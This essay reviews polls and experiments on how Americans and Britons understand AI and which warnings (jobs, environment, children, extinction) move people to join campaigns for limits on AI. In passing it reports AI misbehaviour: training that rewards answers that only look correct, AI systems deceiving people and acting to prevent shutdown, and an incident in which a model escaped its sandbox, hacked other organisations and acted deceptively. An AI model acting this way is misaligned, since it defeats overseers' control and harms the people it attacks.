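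If people need to feel they understand AI before they join a movement about its risks, most Americans may already feel they do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov's August 2025 poll of 1,128 American adults, 62% said they understood what AI is at least a fair amount, and 55% said the same of the issues surrounding it. But only 16% put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 55% named nuclear war.

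In 1982, at the height of the nuclear freeze movement, the newspaper columnist Russell Baker argued the opposite, that citizens could judge experts' policies without mastering the subject. In a column that Meyer quotes, he wrote that nuclear strategy was complicated but not nearly as hard as economics, and President Reagan had just urged every American to have an opinion on his economic policy. The public was "dumb about economics and dumb about nuclear strategy too", but people felt free to doubt an economist whose theory had put them out of work. They deferred to nuclear strategists only because the strategists' theories had not yet failed, and after a failure there would be little point in complaining. Baker wanted people to start doubting at once, since thirty years of expert advice had produced enough weapons to destroy civilisation several times over.

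Baker's argument applies fairly well to AI. Just as a patient can ask for evidence that a drug is safe without knowing any chemistry, a voter can ask whether a company has shown that it will be able to control the system it wants to build. The argument is less helpful when experts disagree, because a sceptical citizen has as much reason to doubt the experts who warn of danger as the ones who offer reassurance. People who can't judge the arguments themselves then need another way to decide whom to believe.

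### The deficit model and climate change

Many of the first scientists to warn about nuclear weapons hoped that public knowledge would settle the matter. Albert Einstein said in 1946, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy," and Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, trusted an informed public to decide rationally. Scholars of science communication later called this hope the deficit model, usually to criticise it. It is the belief that people ignore or resist what scientists recommend because they lack facts, so giving them more facts will increase support.

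Climate campaigners relied for years on explaining the science to the public. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, describes the effort that went into better graphs, technical reports and scripts for rebutting deniers. Campaigners hoped that people who knew the facts would put pressure on governments. But messages such as "97% of scientists agree" had little to do with people's daily lives, and constant warnings of doom led many to denial and helplessness. This is one practitioner's memory, and it doesn't show how the public would have behaved without the graphs.

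Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people perceive risk, published stronger evidence with colleagues in 2012. They tested about 1,500 American adults on basic science and on reasoning with numbers, and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. Under the deficit model, high scorers should worry more. On average they worried very slightly less, but the pattern depended on their values. Concern rose a little with the score among people with egalitarian and communal values, who tend to be on the left, and fell among people with hierarchical and individualist values, who tend to be on the right. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers.

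Kahan's explanation, like Olson's account of free-riding, starts from the fact that one person makes almost no difference to the outcome. Your opinion about the climate won't affect it, but your friends and colleagues may judge you by that opinion. You therefore have good reason to share your group's view, and skill with evidence makes you better at finding support for it.

However, Kahan tested people's knowledge of science in general and didn't teach them anything new about the climate. The psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark did teach people. They reported in 2016 that almost none of the Americans they tested could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Lessons of between 2 and 45 minutes improved people's understanding and made both conservatives and liberals more likely to accept that the planet is warming. So explaining a mechanism can sometimes persuade people. But nobody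 argued back during the lessons, and agreeing that the planet is warming takes much less commitment than joining a campaign about it.

Knowing more about AI would be most likely to divide Americans if its risk were already a partisan issue, and in October 2025 it was not. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults that month and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. College graduates and people whose education ended at high school were equally worried, at 48% each, although graduates were much more likely to support federal funding for AI research (55% against 35%). The parties may be moving apart. A year later, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI was developing too fast, though pace is a different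 question from risk. Campaigners might find it easier to teach the public about AI before the parties take sides.

### What people believe about how AI works

Almost all Americans have heard of AI, but far fewer know how it works. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 96% of adults had heard or read at least a little about it. The share who had heard or read a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022.

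In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a later analysis of their data, reports that 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person was writing each reply. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it was using patterns it had learned to guess which words should come next. Random guessing among the four answers would have scored 25%. Regular users did no better than anyone else, at 27%.

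The question is a little unfair to respondents who chose the database, because many chatbots search the web before they reply, and these respondents may have been describing what they had seen on the screen. But the model still composes the reply, and people who think it is looking up a checked fact are likely to trust it too much.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report asking people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 how systems such as ChatGPT operate. Respondents scored even lower, although they had a chance to earn half a dollar or half a euro for a right answer. Only 24% picked prediction techniques over a predefined set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so many people must have held a definite wrong idea.

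Researchers call such ideas folk theories, meaning informal and often incomplete explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not to the education of the person giving it. Researchers and policymakers have folk theories about AI too, alongside their technical knowledge.

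People can also learn a practical lesson about AI without any theory, though a poll that tests vocabulary can make them look more ignorant than they are. Only 51% of Searchlight's respondents knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up, and 21% thought the word meant that it creates images in its mind. But when Eom and colleagues used plain words, 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer.

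Two other results matter more to a campaign about losing control of AI. When Searchlight asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said they read huge amounts of text, but 33% said programmers wrote down rules. Among Eom and colleagues' respondents, 41.5% agreed that AI systems which generate text and images "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed, and the rest had no view.

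### Why it matters that developers train AI

If campaigners could teach the public one fact about AI, it should probably be that developers train it rather than write its behaviour line by line. When a payroll program pays someone twice, an engineer can look for the faulty instruction and correct it. Developers of a modern AI system choose examples and a way to score its output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the system's settings to improve the score. Nobody picks the individual settings, and none of them is an instruction to obey the operator.

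This makes the system harder to control in two ways. First, developers can't remove a behaviour they dislike by deleting a line of code. They can train the system further and test whether the behaviour has gone, but it may still return in other situations. Second, the score is an imperfect guide to what the system has learned. Suppose human raters reward good answers. One system might learn to solve the user's problem, and another to produce answers that look as if they solve it. Where the raters can't tell the difference, both systems score equally well, so the training doesn't favour the first. The difference might show only later, when somebody relies on an answer that nobody can check.

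Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules an AI system follows will find warnings about loss of control puzzling, because if the system does only what humans tell it to do, the obvious danger is a malicious person. They will also reasonably ask why the programmers don't add a rule against harming people. Learning that nobody wrote the rules answers that question.

Pollsters usually test whether people know a different fact, that chatbots predict words, and knowing this can make people either less or more worried about AI. Sceptics often dismiss chatbots as "just autocomplete", so a person could answer Searchlight's question correctly and conclude that there is nothing to fear. Another person might find it alarming that a system which learned by predicting words can now write software and plan. Campaigners therefore shouldn't read too much into the low scores, or expect higher scores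 to bring them recruits.

The fact that developers train AI doesn't prove that it is dangerous. People bred dogs and cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and mostly kept control of them. Developers can also limit what a system has access to, watch what it does and withdraw it. Training means that control isn't automatic, but it takes further argument to show how likely control is to fail, and how badly. Experts who understand training well disagree about both.

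### Whether people who know more worry more

Some researchers have found that more knowledgeable people worry more about AI, while others have found that they worry less or that education makes no difference. These findings depend a lot on what the researchers counted as knowledge.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including Britain, China and the United States, in December 2025. People who answered all three factual questions correctly agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, income and how risky people thought AI was. The three correct answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, so the quiz probably measured whether people follow news about AI more than whether they know how it works. Socially advantaged respondents, meaning those who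 combined high education and high income with a managerial or professional job, preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) links knowledge of AI more firmly to concern. Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters scored people on sixteen questions about what AI can and can't already do, then described "superhuman AI" that would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Among high scorers, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers.

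That 31-point gap almost certainly overstates the effect of knowledge. To score well, respondents had to know that AI systems can deceive people and can act to prevent a shutdown, and people who already believe this will find warnings more credible. High scorers were also more likely to call benefits good reasons to develop AI. When the pollsters asked about less advanced systems that would match human experts, 91% of high scorers and 68% of low scorers thought curing diseases was a good reason to build them. Perhaps low scorers were less interested in the poll and gave fewer firm answers overall.

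Views differ again among people who say they know a lot about AI. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. Workers in the industry have jobs at stake, and some of the other self-described experts may overestimate their expertise. But campaigners would be wrong to assume that everyone close to the technology fears it.

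In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it, which most people do not expect. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how much of their writing assignments they would let a chatbot do. Those with lower scores were willing to hand over more. Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny. They think the awe this inspires makes people want to use it.

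In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use it and thought it less capable, but feared its impact on humanity more. The link between knowledge and fear was weak. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.11, so differences in knowledge account for little more than 1% of the differences in fear. But if the links are causal, a campaign that explained how AI works could leave people slightly less willing to use it and slightly less afraid of it.

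Bryson Gillette's results and those of Tully and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. People who score well on Bryson Gillette's questions know what AI systems have done, including some disturbing things, while those who score well on Tully and colleagues' questions know more about how the systems work. Understanding how something works tends to make it less impressive, so perhaps people become more worried when they learn what AI can do and less worried when they learn how it does it. Nobody has directly compared the effects of teaching people one or the other, and both sets of results are correlations, which might have other causes.

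### A lecture at Harvard

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to testing what happens when people hear the argument. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the book in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. It asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

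Most of the audience, 54 of 89 people, did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among people who had read a great deal, estimates rose by 3 points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, though two people are too few to show anything. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

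Before the talk, people's familiarity with existential risk was not significantly related to their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, those more familiar with the subject gave lower estimates than newcomers. They may have already heard the arguments and adjusted to them, or they may have known objections that the newcomers did not.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice, or from a wish to agree with the speaker after an hour of listening. One author gave the talk and the other chaired the discussion. The roughly 180 people who came had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 who answered both questionnaires already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and some of them may have left unconvinced.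 Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone to do anything after the talk. They also did not test what anyone had learned, so newcomers could have been responding to the speaker's authority as much as to the reasoning.

### From concern to action

Battiston and colleagues measured action as well as stated intentions. They surveyed 11,418 people about automation and AI, mainly in connection with jobs, and gave some of them a short political statement to read first. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which favoured promoting the technology, protecting workers from it, or both. The survey ended with links to the petitions. Signing takes a minute or two, but only about 3% of respondents did so.

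Knowledge made no detectable difference to how the statements affected people's policy views or their willingness to sign. This finding is limited because the researchers measured what people already knew rather than teaching them anything. They also couldn't match Change.org signatures to individual survey answers, so they can't tell whether the 24% who knew how chatbots work were more likely to sign. The gap between people's stated willingness to sign and the actual signatures is reason enough to distrust any study that measures only what people say they would do.

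Some people act on their worries privately. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, surveyed 2,055 British adults in June and concluded that people who reject AI do not simply lack the skills to use it. Members of Generation Z, in their teens and twenties, used AI more than older people and were overwhelmingly confident in using it, but they were also more likely to think it had more risks than benefits and to limit how much they used it. Familiarity, worry and some kind of action went together in this survey, although confidence with a chatbot isn't the same as knowing how it works, and cutting down on a product is much easier than joining a campaign.

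None of this shows whether people who understand how developers train AI are more likely to join a movement. Elmore, of PauseAI's American branch, may be right that people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting, but nobody has tested that either.

### Whom to believe and what to picture

Most people worry about losing control of AI but can't say how it would happen. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 46% of 1,690 American adults were very concerned about AI systems acting in ways that humans can no longer control or shut down, and another 39% were somewhat concerned. The total, 85%, is about three times the share who could tell Searchlight what a chatbot does. If opinion changed little between the two surveys, at least a quarter of Americans both worry about this and believe that AI can only do what humans tell it to. Their worry must come largely from something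 other than understanding the technology, such as films, news reports or people they trust.

Trust in AI companies is low. In a Verasight survey, only 9% of respondents thought the regulations proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. An executive's warning that AI might kill everyone could therefore sound like an advertisement for a powerful product. Bryson Gillette found more trust in university researchers, international bodies and researchers at nonprofits, although one in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Knowledge may affect whom people believe. People who scored low on knowledge of AI's abilities most often wanted technology companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations.

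People who rely on scientists still have to deal with disagreements among them. Kestin and Soares took their question about extinction from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority thought the danger very large. Campaigners would therefore be accurate in saying that many experts are alarmed, as would opponents who say that the typical expert in 2023 thought extinction unlikely.

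Even so, trust is more likely than technical understanding to have moved people to act. Sign-ups to PauseAI's British branch surged in September 2026 after reports of AI researchers' fears, and Miller credited the researchers' opinion, not their reasoning. But the news of AI agents hacking companies came at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the surge came from trust in the researchers.

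A usable metaphor gives people a picture of the danger without the science, as the shield did for ozone. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted", which conveys the fact about training in three words. It is less frightening than a hole in a shield, since growing things is familiar and usually harmless. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment on the systems behind chatbots, gives some reason to think such descriptions matter. Its title reports that one of them changed people's beliefs about what the systems are like. The researchers gave another group an explanation of the mechanism and checked their understanding by asking how a model picks its next word and whether it needs a lot of data. Neither approach tested a metaphor for losing control, and the evidence that a good metaphor raises concern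 still comes mainly from ozone.

Understanding how developers train AI should be most useful for spotting false accounts of the danger. Someone who knows that nobody wrote the system's behaviour can reject the claim that it only follows its programmers' instructions, even when a trusted person makes it. A metaphor offers less protection, because people can stretch it to fit the wrong problem, as Spaniards did with the ozone hole. This inference is plausible but untested, since none of these surveys or experiments asked people to tell a true account of the campaigners' warnings from a false one. Psychologists have tested whether warning people about misleading arguments in advance helps them resist, but such a warning differs from a lesson in machine learning.

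Knowing how AI works would also not help people recognise a false account of what campaigners want. A computer scientist who had never read PauseAI's demand could be misled about it as easily as anyone else.

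## Which warnings move people to act

A campaign for limits on advanced AI can open with the danger of extinction or with near-term harms. Researchers and campaign consultants have tested both kinds of warning since 2025. Extinction came last in the two tests that ranked it against other harms. But those tests differ on which warning works best, and they rely mostly on what people said they would do. They also predate PauseAI's surge of sign-ups in September 2026, which followed warnings of extinction.

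### Eleven arguments in Britain

In March 2026, Social Change Lab completed a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested eleven arguments about AI, covering harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction, and measured how willing people were to act after reading them. The group wrote in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that environmental harms were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most often unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

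On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports these scores without the formula or the raw differences. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab gave the strongest argument 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms, but the scores don't show how large either effect was. The environmental and extinction arguments could have made an extra 7% and 1% of people willing to act, respectively, or an extra 35% and 5%. A campaigner might have good reasons to ignore the first difference but would be foolish to ignore the second.

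More than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence than a stated intention. Battiston and colleagues got signatures from only about 3% of their respondents, perhaps because they sent people to an outside website. But Social Change Lab's figure combines all the participants, whichever argument they read, so it doesn't show that the extinction argument produced fewer signatures. If each participant read one argument, about 300 people read each, and the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points to rule out chance. The petition was also for regulation, which is a much smaller demand than a freeze.

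Anger was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act, while fear and anxiety did not predict it. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. The link with anger doesn't prove that anger causes action, since people who are inclined to protest may be quicker to get angry. If anger does cause action, that would help explain extinction's low score. It is easier to be angry with a company that raises a town's electricity bills than about extinction, which hasn't happened and which, in most accounts, nobody would intend.

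The ranking could also change with the news. Participants expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images.

The finding that warnings about the environment move people most suits both Social Change Lab and one of its donors. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. However, Social Change Lab registered its plans for the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. It also acknowledged in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

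### Jobs and children in the United States

Messages about jobs ranked first in an American survey reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The survey was designed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 adults responded to 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages.

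This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which is useful because people who rate them one at a time tend to give them all high marks. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, so chance is unlikely to explain the broad ranking.

Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came second, with little difference between the three versions. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

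The method shows which message people prefer, but not how many would act on it. Suppose a message about jobs would get 10% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 9%. If most people find the jobs message slightly more compelling, they will pick it nearly every time the two appear together, and the extinction message will look ineffective. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, lowered the mental health score, which would otherwise have been about average.

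| Harm | Social Change Lab, Britain (score) | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States (place among six themes) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | First |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Children | Not tested separately | Second |
| Extinction | 14 | Last |

Nobody tested a warning about the environment in the United States, so it could not have ranked first there. Focus groups may help explain the disagreement about jobs. Americans in these groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. A warning about jobs might therefore be compelling without giving people a reason to campaign. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicising AI made people less likely to mobilise, which is another reason for caution.

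Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in their conclusion too. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI. They wanted to show campaigners how to mobilise the public, and their paper recommends the strategy that their test supports. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay by someone who works in climate communication, relies on their findings but notes that the paper argues for a particular strategy.

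### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to a warning about extinction, one of which is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, people respond to such reminders by defending their self-esteem and worldview, and may play down or reject the message. A book title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention but make them dismiss the argument.

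Another barrier is that people underestimate quantities that keep doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but most people guess far less. Some warnings about AI depend on this kind of growth, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. People who expect steady progress will find these warnings unrealistic.

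The last barrier is a lack of personal experience. People remember and engage with information more easily when they can connect it to themselves, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films offer a substitute, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that *The Terminator* makes the danger seem like fiction.

None of these explanations comes from an experiment on AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede, and the explanation about death fits their results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as much as a rogue machine does, yet they scored higher than inequality and mental health. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues mention the film, but reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.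 This defends the explanation about experience well, but it doesn't explain why a film about mass death failed to trigger the defences that supposedly protect people from thinking about death.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits Trippenbach and colleagues with a third barrier different from the one they gave. In its version, a story in which everyone dies has no victim to rescue and gives the audience no role. This may be a better explanation than theirs. It fits Social Change Lab's finding that concern for other people predicts action, and it suggests telling people whom they could protect and how.

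The essay also reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing Seismic's survey of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%. The apparent fall may come from comparing answers to different questions. In Verasight's American poll of June 2026, 85% of respondents were still at least somewhat concerned.

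### Making a catastrophe believable

People may respond more to real events than to any warning. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk, signed by prominent researchers. The British government's AI summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose with news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data reflects curiosity rather than commitment, and it swings with the news. But it suggests that a death people could picture made them think about regulation when a warning from experts had not.

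A real event also seems to have changed the results of two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show which passages they like. In July the script supported its warning about catastrophe by quoting Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

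Between the two rounds, more details came out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what happened. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Some brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, but they did not think the danger any less real. Engagious concluded that the incident made later dangers plausible to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering.

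The script that worked began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then covered the Hugging Face incident, followed by possible catastrophes. It ended with six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A rival script about the benefits of AI did poorly with both groups.

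Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and reports no control group. It also changed more than one part of the script between rounds. In the August version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, as could the incident's appearance in the news. Engagious doesn't report trying the same material in another order, so we can't tell whether starting with present problems mattered. Describing a real incident clearly may have been enough.

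Other results also suggest that people respond more to dangers they can picture. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction itself did. War gives people a way to imagine how AI could kill on a large scale. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. So a future danger can be more compelling than a present one if the story is good enough, and extinction may score low partly because campaigners describe it vaguely.

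### Whether one fear crowds out another

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Critics of campaigns about existential risk often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. To test this, Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read about catastrophe while others read about present harms or benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that present harms worried people more throughout.

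This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for bills. Discussion of extinction could still take up space that critics would rather give to job losses, even if no reader became less worried about jobs. Also, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their results don't show which message would get more people to join a campaign.

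Hoes and Gilardi's finding gives campaigners no reason to leave extinction out. They can mention it without undermining an ally who talks about harm to children, and a message that contains both harms need not weaken either warning. The order of the warnings might still matter for holding people's attention.

### What people say and what they do

Climate campaigners have run larger tests of what moves people to act than anyone has run on AI. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, of adverts inviting people to register their interest in a local climate talk. The trial reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some adverts made a polite request and others gave an urgent instruction, and the pictures also varied. People said they preferred the polite messages, but the urgent ones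 worked better, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026).

That is a serious problem for any test that asks people which message would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues ran such a test, and their respondents may have been as wrong about themselves as these Facebook users were. The ranking could still be right, since the advertising trial varied how Extinction Rebellion asked, not which harm it warned about. People might predict their response to a frightening topic more accurately than their response to a bossy tone, but a trial would have to count actions to show whether they do.

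The advertising trial also has limits. Registering interest takes a few seconds, and many people who register for a talk never go. Facebook's software tends to show adverts to users who seem likely to respond, so two adverts can reach slightly different audiences. Extinction Rebellion is also well known in Britain, and an urgent instruction from a group that nobody has heard of might just annoy people.

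*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison. It tested 17 ways of encouraging about 31,000 Americans to support action on climate change publicly, politically and with money. Testing them all at once on the same population made their effects easier to compare than if separate teams had tested them in different years. The most consistently effective message was that people could succeed by acting together and that taking part would feel good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Appeals to moral values such as purity and sanctity also did well, including among Republicans.

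The better of these two messages addresses the doubt of Theusch, the truck driver who saw no way to stop automation. In Olson's terms, it raises people's estimate of *p*, the chance that taking part makes a difference, and adds a private reward for turning up. Neither message works by making the threat sound worse. AI campaigners have argued a great deal about which harm to put first, but they might gain more by explaining why a few thousand extra supporters could change a vote in Congress or Parliament.

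The megastudy also found that messages about the co-benefits of climate action, such as better health and economic growth, had virtually no effect. "It feels intuitive that co-benefits should motivate people," said Vlasceanu, one of the researchers, in an article from Stanford University (2026). The result suggests that promoting a freeze on AI as a way to protect jobs or save water may not win support. It is weaker evidence against campaigning on jobs directly, because people who fear losing their jobs don't see keeping them as a side benefit.

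Ten points is a large effect for a short message, but it is the best result from the most successful of 17 attempts, and the actions were easy ones that people took within a study. *Messages, frames and messengers* predicts modest effects for AI too, from a few percentage points to just over ten in the groups a campaign targets, so no wording is likely to turn a march of 300 people into one of 300,000.

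### Whether to lead with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a public movement has to begin with harms people already recognise. The technology founder in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* agrees, pointing out that about 300 people came to PauseAI's London march in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes more effort than signing, and the open letter against superintelligence collected far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition. The Pennsylvania petitioners were also asking a local authority to reject one building, so each had a far better chance of affecting the outcome than someone marching for an international agreement, regardless of which warning the march used.

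The case for emphasising near-term harms is still fairly strong for a group that wants broad support. Extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries also found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A campaign about children or jobs can draw on concerns that are already prominent, so it doesn't have to persuade people to care about a new one.

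But a small group may need committed recruits more than broad appeal. Suppose it advertises to a million people. A message about children gets 20,000 of them to sign a petition and 50 to volunteer every week, while a message about extinction gets 5,000 to sign and 200 to volunteer. A test of average willingness would rank extinction lower, yet a group short of organisers should prefer the extinction message. PauseAI, which argues for a movement about existential risk in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, needs committed recruits because volunteers largely run its local chapters.

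These numbers are invented, and no published test has measured whether warnings of extinction attract fewer but more dedicated people. Trippenbach and colleagues offer some indirect support. They note that early warnings of mortal danger moved today's AI safety community to act, and they consider its members unusual for that reason. They therefore don't expect the public to respond the same way, but a recruiter could equally use their observation to decide whom to look for.

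Their survey also contains contrary evidence. One group, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", includes about 20 million people across the five countries and protests much more often than average. Its members use AI enthusiastically but worry acutely about their own jobs. Another group, the "World Guardians", numbers about 31 million. They vote and sign petitions, worry about climate change more than most people, and think about existential risk mainly where AI adds to existing dangers such as war. If future activists come from these groups, campaigners could recruit many of them without starting with the risk of extinction.

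The sign-ups to PauseAI in September 2026 are the best evidence that warnings of extinction can draw large numbers of people. They came after both tests, which took place in October 2025 and March 2026. The September warnings gave a date and came with news of real hacking by AI agents, so the danger was closer and easier to picture than in earlier messages. Social Change Lab's own findings suggest that a nearer threat moves people more. Extinction may have scored badly in the tests because it still seemed remote, and the same test today might give a different order. But most of the people who signed up may never do anything else.

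Legislators may respond to different arguments than the public does. By talking about catastrophic risk, ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. A legislator can sit through a briefing, ask questions and consult experts, which makes it easier to explain an argument that is too long for a slogan. Kestin and Soares's event at Harvard moved many newcomers, which also suggests that the argument works better at length. One reader of *Messages, frames and messengers* suggested in a reply that policy audiences and professional groups might matter more than the general public.

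But backing a statement is easier for a politician than voting for a costly law, and ControlAI's success doesn't show what those parliamentarians would do if companies or voters objected. Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page accounted for the views of economic elites and organised interests and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on American policy. Paul Burstein's review of earlier research found more influence, especially on issues the public considers important. If Burstein is right, private briefings and a public campaign could help each other, and each could use the argument that suits its audience.

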